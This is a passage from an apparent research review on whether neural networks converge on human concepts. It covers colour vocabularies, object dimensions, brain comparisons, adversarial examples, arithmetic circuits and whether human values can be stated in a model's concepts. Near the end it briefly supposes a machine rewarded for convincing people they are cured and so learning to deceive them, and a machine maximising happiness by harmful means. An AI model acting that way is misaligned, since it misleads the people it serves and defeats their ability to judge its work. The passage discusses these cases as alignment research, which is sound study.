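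*Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* finds that language models approach the information-bottleneck limit for predicting the text that comes next, which is yet another standard of efficiency. A model that is efficient by this standard need not resemble a colour vocabulary that is efficient by the standard of human perception.

The finding that human categories differ from the clusters that best fit a model's space still stands. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept looser categories because these support flexible reasoning, but their experiments didn't test this in people. Among 13 models, they found no significant correlation between the compression score and performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning ($r = -0.20$), so tighter clusters don't seem to make a model more capable.

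### Whether clusters reveal a model's concepts

K-means gives the most weight to the directions in which vectors vary most, so it can miss a concept that a network stores in a direction with little variation, even if later layers use that concept. It also assigns each word to a single cluster, although a robin is a bird, an animal and something people see in gardens. The choice of layer also affects the results. CLIP's correlation with typicality on the 1973 data falls from 0.53 in the input layer to 0.13 in the layer with the best clusters.

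Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that raw distances understate agreement. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, they fitted a linear transformation of image networks' representations to one set of human similarity judgements. The transformation substantially improved agreement with two other sets. A linear transformation can only reweight and combine what a representation already contains, so the networks must have held more of the structure in human judgements than their raw distances showed.

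Another approach is to ask a model questions and build a map of its concepts from the answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) did this with several tasks, including checking whether concepts had particular features and comparing concepts in groups of three. The table shows how much of the variation in human distances between concepts each of the model's maps explained.

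| Source of the model's map | Human feature lists | Human comparisons of three | Human ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Comparisons of three | 82% | 80% | 69% |

These figures show much closer agreement than the typicality correlations do, but they vary with the task. People's answers were more consistent across tasks than the model's, which makes it harder to say which map shows the model's concepts.

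People and models may use different kinds of similarity to answer the same question. In examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people sometimes match a cat with "meow" because the two go together, whereas models match it with a rat because both are animals. The paper treats this pattern as tentative, but if it holds, some of the measured disagreement comes from different meanings of "similar" rather than different boundaries for "cat".

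A high clustering score is therefore good evidence that a model separates the categories, but a low one is poor evidence that it can't.

### Colour names from language models

Colour offers a better comparison because researchers can score people and models by the same standard. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave 39 models the 330 colour chips from the World Color Survey, either as images or as red, green and blue values. Each model had to choose from a fixed list of English colour words.

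Many models used simpler colour systems than English speakers do, though Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to the English system. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally matched English better, but Llama 3.3 70B, which is both large and instruction-tuned, matched it poorly. Olmo 2 32B and a small Qwen model produced categories closer to those of other languages in the survey than to those of English.

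This ability seems to depend on human writing and instruction. All the models struggled when colours were given as coordinates in CIELAB, a perceptual colour space that people rarely use in ordinary text. Olmo's agreement with English rose only slightly while it was pre-trained to predict text, and most of the improvement came with instruction training. Pressure to compress text may therefore not have been enough to produce English colour categories, or the model may already have had the categories but not yet been able to follow the task.

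The second experiment tested whether models could do more than repeat English. It used an iterated-learning chain like those run with people, except that every learner was a model. The prompt described the chips only as having "features" and never mentioned colour.

In all four models, random vocabularies became more efficient and more like human ones, and most of the gain came within about four generations. Gemini's final vocabularies covered the human range of complexity, but those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up simpler. Imel and Zaslavsky suspect that these three are worse at learning from many examples in a prompt, because most of them immediately switched to a simple system when given 14 words and 84 examples.

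Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and are not merely repeating their training data. Gemini's results support this conclusion. It outperformed a simple clustering algorithm, and rotating its final categories around the hue circle made them less efficient. The rotation test was less conclusive for the other three models.

In an additional test, Gemini had to learn words for circles like those in the human chains, and it struggled when the prompt described each circle's size and angle with a pair of numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that the web probably has no text linking such numbers to how the circles look, but often represents colours as numbers. Gemini's success with colour may therefore have relied on what people have written about colour, even though the words were new.

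When Gemini received pictures of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations. They depended on both size and angle, while people in most of the human chains had sorted the circles by one or the other. Imel and Zaslavsky show only four of the Gemini chains and have not yet measured their efficiency.

### The odd one out

Colour categories depend on a few dimensions that researchers already understand. For ordinary objects, researchers first have to find out which properties people use. One method is an odd-one-out test, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The main dataset has 4.7 million such choices covering 1,854 kinds of object. Researchers give each object a weight on dimensions such as "food-related" or "round", and adjust these until the weights predict the choices.

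Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same method to VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They simulated 20 million choices by finding the two objects in each group of three with the most similar representations and treating the third as the odd one out. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. But most of the human dimensions concerned what objects are or are for, while many of the network's concerned how they look, such as whether they are green or stringy. Four other networks showed the same bias.

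Two learners can agree about most objects for different reasons. One might group vegetables together because they are plants and food, while another relies partly on their being green. The two will agree about lettuce and broccoli but may disagree about a green sponge.

In a later paper, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked whether the dimensions that networks share are the same as those of humans. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and matched them one to one between models. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared across models, where 0 is chance. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

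Raters looked at the images with the largest weights on a dimension and said what, if anything, the images had in common. They could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions reflected the meaning of the objects, either alone or together with their appearance. This fits the idea that convergence favours human concepts, though raters can only recognise properties that people notice.

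The match with people's choices was more modest. Each model's more widely shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for its other dimensions and 33% for guessing. Even a perfect model would reach only about 68% because people disagree with each other, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). The less widely shared dimensions also contributed as much as the shared ones to the similarities each model computed between images. Much of how a model compares objects is therefore not shared with other models or with people.

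Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same test in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collecting 4.7 million choices. Xinhua (2025) reported that these choices yielded 66 dimensions, and that models trained on both images and text made choices more similar to people's than the other models did.

Images may help because text leaves out some human experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do, such as how something smells or which part of the body people use with it. Muttenthaler and colleagues found different gaps in image networks, which represented food and animals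 well but not royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne look quite different, and a photograph may not show the social role that connects them.

### Comparisons with brains

Brain recordings measure human representations in a way that doesn't depend on how people interpret a question. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In most of them, researchers gave a model and a person the same material, then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the person's brain responses. The better the map predicts new responses, the higher the score. Several studies found higher scores for larger models.

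The closer match between larger models and brains is weaker evidence than it appears, because larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to work with. In one study in the review, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in text prediction, and therefore in compression, did not improve the match.

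López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless read the evidence as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis. It seems safer to conclude only that training gives models some structure that brains share. It is uncertain whether more capable models share more of it.

Pictures and text seem to lead to partly similar structure. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that language models' representations of captions correspond to brain responses in people looking at the pictures. In the 2026 study of vision models, Mahner and colleagues also used recordings from two macaque monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps to recognise objects. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted these recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74.

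### Copied or found

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that the models learned from text, photographs and labels that people produced, so agreement may show only that a model copied its categories from its data. Even uncaptioned photographs are selective, because photographers choose things people care about and usually center them in the frame.

Language models copy some human category boundaries, including those between colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky cite work by Marjieh and colleagues in which language models reproduced both the English and the Russian colour systems. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If a model separates the two in Russian but not in English, it is following each language's convention, because the structure of colour alone can't explain the difference.

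To separate the influence of captions from that of photographs, Mahner and colleagues compared nine models trained on the same collection of web pictures. Models trained on pictures alone had dimensions at least as widely shared as those of models trained on pictures and captions. Copying from captions therefore can't fully explain the shared dimensions, though people's choices of which pictures to take and upload may still have influenced them.

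Other results in the same paper show that human choices matter. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise human-defined categories of objects and scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056 for how widely its dimensions were shared, while models trained on varied objects scored just over 0.1.

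Mahner and colleagues also tested nine models that had been trained further on human similarity judgements, using a method from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). In eight of them, this training made the dimensions more like those of other networks. Human judgements thus seem to reflect what networks have in common. But most of those networks had also learned from human photographs or labels, so the result fits either explanation.

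The monkey results are more informative because monkeys don't read captions or take photographs. The match between their brains and the networks' shared dimensions can't come from the monkeys having learned human language. Still, monkeys and people have similar eyes and common ancestors, and the experimenters used images of everyday human objects. The match is therefore evidence of convergence only among learners with similar vision.

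Training on non-human data would better test whether models can arrive at human categories without copying them. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models of molecules and materials, which had learned from atomic structures, with one another but not with the categories chemists use. A more direct experiment would train a network on continuous recordings from cameras on wild animals, without captions or labels, and then compare its categories with people's, including on borderline cases. Copying would not easily explain close agreement. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the network would also lack human senses and needs. People would still have chosen the cameras and the animals, so the data would not be completely free of human influence.

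Another experiment could train two networks on the same generated pictures of coloured objects, one with ordinary English captions and the other with captions in an invented language that has a single word for red and green. If the second network did not separate red from green objects in its representation, its categories would come from the captions. If it still separated them for purposes other than captioning, it would have learned the distinction from the pictures.

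A third possibility is to give people and models something new to both, so that neither can rely on existing words. The circles come closest to this. People and Gemini both turned random categories of circles into regular ones, but they tended to draw the boundaries differently.

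## Features that networks use and people do not

Some networks rely on alien features, which are properties of their inputs that people neither notice nor name. If many networks share an alien feature, they converge with each other but not on a human concept, and if only one network has it, there is no convergence of either kind.

### Patterns invisible to people

An attacker can often make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers used to regard these adversarial examples mostly as aberrations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them exploit real patterns in the data.

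In their framework, a feature is a function $f$ that gives each picture $x$ a number. Let the correct label $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

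A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose pictures have 900 pixels whose brightness varies independently. In pictures of dogs, each pixel is on average a tenth of a standard deviation brighter than the midpoint, and in pictures of cats it is a tenth darker. One pixel identifies the animal correctly 54% of the time, but the total brightness does so 99.9% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a dog picture by two tenths of a standard deviation, the total becomes typical of a cat picture, but a person who looks at the shape still sees a dog. Compression pressure favors using the total because it supplies at least 0.98 of the 1 bit needed to name the animal.

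To test whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a target class for each photograph, changed the pixels slightly until a network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A person would say the new labels were wrong. They then trained new networks on only these altered pictures and tested whether the networks could classify ordinary ones. They repeated the test on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

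| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one target class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because its visible features always point to the wrong class. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that relied on shape would classify ordinary dogs as cats.

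Different networks also share these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. This supports the claim that learners find shared solutions, but counts against the claim that those solutions are the concepts people use.

Such features are arguably natural for the data the network saw, since networks succeed on ordinary pictures and the best code depends on the source and on how much each kind of error matters. In the example with 900 pixels, either half of the picture identifies the animal 98% of the time, so the variable behind the pattern is close to a natural latent. That variable is whether the animal is a dog, which people also represent, but people and the network use different evidence for it. They agree on ordinary photographs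 and disagree once someone changes the brightness without changing the shape, much as "green" and "grue" diverge only after time $t$.

Some of the evidence may also be less strange than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of objects that people also use to recognize them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

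The reply fails for adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one trained network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the 2019 result but also found attacks of this kind. They compared each attacked network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. If an attack also changed the other networks' predictions, it probably used a pattern in the data. If it did not, Crawford and colleagues classified it as exploiting a bug. Weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data.

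Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures from attacks designed not to transfer, the network returned to the correct label 86% of the time, compared with only 4.5% for ordinary attacks. The training data can't explain why one network has a bug that others trained on the same data lack, so bugs count against convergence between networks.

### Differences that networks ignore

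Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Two physically different inputs are metamers for a learner if it responds to them the same way. For a learner that responds only to barking, a barking dog and a loudspeaker playing a bark are metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by adjusting random noise until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers and performed near chance on those from the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as confidently as the originals.

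Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so human-made categories were not the cause. People also mostly couldn't understand late-layer metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, made metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap between people and networks.

Other networks also had trouble recognising these metamers. People found a network's metamers easier to recognise when other networks recognised them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people more easily recognise metamers made to match several networks at once. Groups of transformers were an exception, so the effect depends on the networks' design. Where it holds, it fits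 Mahner and colleagues' finding that people can more easily interpret the dimensions that vision models share most widely.

### Whether scale and robust training remove the differences

A second reply is that these are flaws of small or poorly trained networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and raised the record for accuracy under strong attacks to 74%. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. In a small test, people also scored about 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Robustness benchmarks therefore overstate the gap between networks and people, though a large gap remains.

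Scale also helps with visible distortions. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on changes such as geometric masks and artistic renderings. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often on models ten times as large. These figures partly overlap, since larger models tended to have more data. Six people who sorted masked pictures into ten classes were right more than 93% of the time even with the heaviest masks, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply with the lightest. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current vision-language models remain vulnerable to adversarial images.

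Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that nobody would ever photograph. They measured how many independent directions these images vary in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

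The measure is 2 when the variance is equal in two directions and about 1.2 when it is split nine to one. Each small picture in the main experiment consists of 3,072 numbers.

| Set of images | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Images that a standard network puts in the class | about 3,060 |
| Images that CLIP matches to "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 |
| Images that the most robust networks put in the class | about 250 |

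Samples from the larger sets usually look like noise to people. With full-size images, the set that CLIP matched to a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the sets it matched to real descriptions. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, and the most robust produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

The comparison with people is uneven because the first row counts only photographs. People would also recognise drawings, colour negatives and noisy pictures of a dog, so the human set must have more than ten dimensions. But they wouldn't see a dog in the noise that CLIP classifies as one.

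*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and robust networks classified the same images. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that one network confidently put in one class, such as lion, and another put in a different class, such as race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures using four robust networks. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture. Seventeen other robust networks also classified the pictures.

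| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Person and one of the two networks that a picture was designed to divide | 49–51% |
| Person and one of the other two original networks | 65–72% |
| Person and one of the 17 additional networks | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 additional networks | 67.2% |
| Two people | 81.3% |

Agreement in the first row could have been higher than 50%. In a simulation where one of the original networks had human category boundaries, that network agreed with people 86–88% of the time. Actual agreement stayed near chance even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

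These pictures are deliberately difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Robust training constrains a network only near its training pictures, and far from them category boundaries can fall almost anywhere. The 17 additional networks agreed with one another as rarely as they agreed with people, so they had not converged on a shared non-human boundary. Their agreement with people did not correlate significantly with their size, accuracy or robustness.

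The evidence suggests that scaling up networks makes them less sensitive to distortion but does not reliably lead them to learn human categories. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which are much smaller than today's leading general-purpose models.

### Addition on circles

A network can also solve a familiar problem by an unfamiliar method. Small networks trained to add numbers on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2, often arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this as a regular finding across studies. The number $a$ sits at the angle $\alpha = 30a$ degrees and has coordinates $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$.

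Suppose the question is which month comes six months after August. August is month 8, at 240 degrees, and six is at 180. A network can add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The result is (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60 degrees and is therefore February. Researchers call this method the Clock.

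Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method in similar networks, which they named the Pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out its steps. The network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, which gives a point at 210 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. It then doubles the angle to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60. The score for a possible answer at angle $\gamma$ is

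$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The first factor, which the Clock's score lacks, is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of months, for instance, January and July average to the centre, so the angle is lost. A Pizza network needs additional circles, with the numbers in other positions, to handle such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues found that a small change in a network's width or attention strength could switch it between the Clock and Pizza methods. This seems to count against convergence, but two later papers report similarities between the methods. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Pizza's geometry is a flattened version of the Clock's. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network combine partial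 information from several circles in the same general way. Whether the two kinds of network have converged therefore depends on how detailed a description of their methods we use. Each network's answers can be translated perfectly into the other's, but some of the intermediate steps can't, because the Pizza's average can erase information that the Clock keeps.

Language models use circles too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To check whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it an addition problem with one number changed, then inserted activations built only from the line and circles for the original number. This moved the model towards the original answer 86% as strongly as inserting the original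 number's real activations did. The figure was only 66% for multiplication by 1.5, so the line and circles don't capture everything the model uses for other tasks.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months. The model represents the months as a circle but doesn't use the circle to add. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of one layer, help with all the addition-like tasks tested.

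*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the AI research company Goodfire, works through the sum 6 + 8. The answer is at position 0 on the circle of 2, at 4 on the circle of 5 and at 4 on the circle of 10. Those positions also fit 4, 24 and 34, so the model needs the circle of 100 to single out 14. When the model's answer was a month, Goodfire could change it by moving the model's activations around the circles, but only by making the circles many times their natural size. This is good evidence that the circles affect the answer, though the explanation is incomplete.

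Most parts of this unfamiliar method are familiar. A number's position on the circle of 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and its position on the circle of 10 gives its last digit. These periods also appear to come from human notation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text.

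The same study also found that similar statistical patterns don't guarantee similar concepts. Three networks trained on the same text all had the expected periods. A linear classifier could read a number's last digit from a transformer and a newer recurrent network, with scores of 85 and 78, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, although the LSTM's period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

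### Chess concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

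This result weakens the claim that shared summaries are mostly the concepts people already use, although AlphaZero could still have all the human concepts as well as others. It also shows that people can learn an unfamiliar concept, but four experts are too few to show how often, and most people would find these concepts harder to learn. The grandmasters' better play doesn't prove that they learned exactly AlphaZero's concept, since a rule of thumb might give the same moves in the positions tested and different moves elsewhere.

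### Disorder in the network and in the tool

AlphaZero's concepts were orderly enough to teach, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary training often produces messier ones. According to its fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a network tends to split what should be one concept into separate pieces, which then interfere with unrelated behaviour. For example, a network might have one mechanism for recognising dogs indoors and another for dogs outdoors, and the indoor mechanism might also respond to sofas.

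Good performance can hide such disorder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on everything observed and still respond differently when someone intervenes. Suppose the two learners in the park have made identical predictions so far, but the bark learner assumes that barking causes wagging and the wag learner assumes the reverse. If someone muzzles every animal, the bark learner expects only one in five to wag, while the wag learner still expects half to.

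If this kind of disorder is common and differs between networks, it contradicts the claim that compression pressure has shared solutions. But the disorder isn't inevitable. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes a small task in which a fully trained network kept two hidden variables separate, as an ideal reasoner would, while a network that could adjust only its input and output connections gradually mixed them. The 28 neurons in Llama are another counterexample, because the model reuses one mechanism where the hypothesis would predict several. Goodfire attributes the reuse to the limited number of parameters, which is a form of compression pressure.

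Researchers can easily mistake disorder in the tool they use to find features for disorder in the network itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features than a newer one. The language model was the same throughout, so its training can't explain these differences.

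The circle of months shows how this can happen. Suppose the months are equally common and evenly spaced, and an autoencoder has four features to describe them. One autoencoder might place its features at January, April, July and October, and another at February, May, August and November. Both describe the circle equally well, yet they have no feature in common. The network's circle is orderly and stable, but an autoencoder has to describe it as a list of separate directions.

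Other limits come from the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can work well without finding reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features autoencoders find are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

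To find out whether networks learn different features, researchers would have to train several autoencoders on each of several networks. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between autoencoders trained on different networks is no evidence that the networks differ. Only a clearly lower overlap would be evidence, and researchers would still need to check that the unmatched features affect what each network does by changing the activations.

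## Whether human values can be stated in shared concepts

People could use a model's concepts to tell it what they value only if three separate claims are true:

- Representation: the model's ontology contains what someone would need to state human values.
- Location: people can find that part of the ontology.
- Action: the model uses it to decide what to do.

Understanding what people want, revealing that understanding, and acting on it for their benefit are separate things. A con artist can deceive his victims because he understands very well what they want, but an investigator may never get him to reveal what he knows, and he certainly doesn't use it to help his victims.

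Convergence bears directly on whether a network represents a human concept. It also helps with locating the concept, because a method that finds it in one network is more likely to work on another if both store it in similar ways. But a correspondence between two networks can exist and still be hard to find, as the experiments on translating text embeddings showed. Convergence has no bearing on how a network uses its concepts to choose actions. For example, two chess programs could share all their concepts and give every position the same score, but if one picks the move with the highest score and the other picks the move with the lowest, the second plays to lose.

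### Values as functions of latent variables

A common way to formalise values is as a function that assigns a number to every possible world. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth rejects this. The world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone's model of it included them, so quantum fields can't be the inputs to what people want. The inputs are variables in a person's own model, such as trees and friends. If these variables are $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_n$, the person wants the action $a$ that maximises

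$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_n)\mid a\,]$$

where the probabilities also come from the person's model.

Most of these inputs are latent. Nobody directly observes a friend's happiness, and someone who cares about a friend wants them to be happy, not just to look happy. A machine has its own latent variables $\Gamma$, and happiness may not be among them. If $\Gamma$ determines the person's variables through some function $g$, the machine can calculate and pursue $U(g(\Gamma))$. Natural latents guarantee that such a function exists, but other latents don't. Alignment researchers use the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of directing a machine at things in a person's model.

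Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem* (2021) uses depression as an example of a human concept that may have no translation into a machine's model. People talk about depression as a hidden cause of various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand it only as a hidden cause, while a machine tracked each link between the conditions and had no variable for depression. Making the machine use the human model would waste its better model, and rewarding it for convincing people that they were cured would encourage it to deceive them.

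Demski suggests that people should judge the machine by whether its estimates of depression are accurate, as far as they can tell, rather than by whether they match their own. People already treat experts this way. A patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's view of how depressed they are over their own, even if they can't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

Some human concepts refer to nothing. In an example that Demski develops from Wentworth's, a community justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation. They might instead give up every value they had based on ghosts, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. A perfect forecast of their reaction wouldn't show which response was right, since they might not trust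 their own first reaction. Giving the machine a more accurate model of the world doesn't help, because that model is less likely to include ghosts.

It may not be possible to translate the concepts first and deal with the values afterwards. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that any complete account of what guides human choices must depend on how people divide up the possibilities. For example, someone who thinks of stray dogs only as a nuisance may start to care about them after learning to tell them apart. A machine that described the dogs in finer or coarser terms than a person does could change what seemed to matter.

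### Wentworth's estimates

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* starts with a simulation of every molecule in some human beings. The simulation contains all the information about their values, just as a simulated forest contains all the information about its trees. But nothing in it is labelled "tree" or "value", and finding the combination of molecules that corresponds to either would be difficult. Accurate prediction therefore guarantees that a model represents human values only in this weak sense.

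Some neural networks have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks their limited capacity makes them rely on natural abstractions, and he expects something similar for values. Evolution put both trees and human values together haphazardly, yet "tree" is still a good summary. In his analogy, people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

He saw about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple embedding of human values. He was more doubtful that further training would make a system with such an embedding pursue those values, and gave that a 10–20% chance. He put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%.

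In December 2021, Wentworth put at least 85% probability on a narrower claim, that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He seems to have included in that figure the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. He was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures.

People can share concepts but combine them differently. Two voters, for example, can mean the same things by "liberty" and "equality" and weigh them in opposite ways. If ten yes-or-no concepts describe a situation, there are 1,024 possible situations and $2^{1024}$ ways to sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. If each concept that applies adds a fixed amount to a total, ten weights and a threshold are enough to specify the sorting. So whether people can state their values briefly also depends on how they combine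 the things they care about.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell propose that people learn about their own values from reward signals in the brain, much as readers learn about a fictional character from the text. On this view, values are another latent variable, and a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation compresses those signals. Compression also helps to decide whether values have changed. If someone's rewards shift for years after having a child, the shortest description is probably that their values changed. With a drug rush, the simpler explanation is that the drug distorted the reward signal, just as a television whose left half turns blue is most simply explained by a fault in the set.

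Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that the signals might not compress well. It can also be unclear which description is best. A commenter on their essay gives the example of rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it, then seek it out. The rats may have changed their values, or they may have valued a stable internal balance all along. By Wentworth and Lorell's criterion, the second description is right if it compresses the rewards better.

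In November 2025, Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* distinguished values, roughly what a person yearns for, from goodness, roughly what a culture tells people to value. Language models train on text that is full of moral teaching but contains no direct record of anyone's reward signals, so a model could represent goodness well and values poorly. The gap between values and goodness may be smaller than Wentworth suggests, because praise and blame also shape what people yearn for.

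### Complexity and fragility

The best-known opposing case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues that these don't reduce to one another. More freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful machine designed only to maximise happiness would use a more effective method, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum pleasure.

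Human values are also products of a particular history. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that genetic fitness is a very abstract idea, and that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Animals couldn't evolve the goal of fitness itself, so they evolved many separate drives that had helped their ancestors reproduce.

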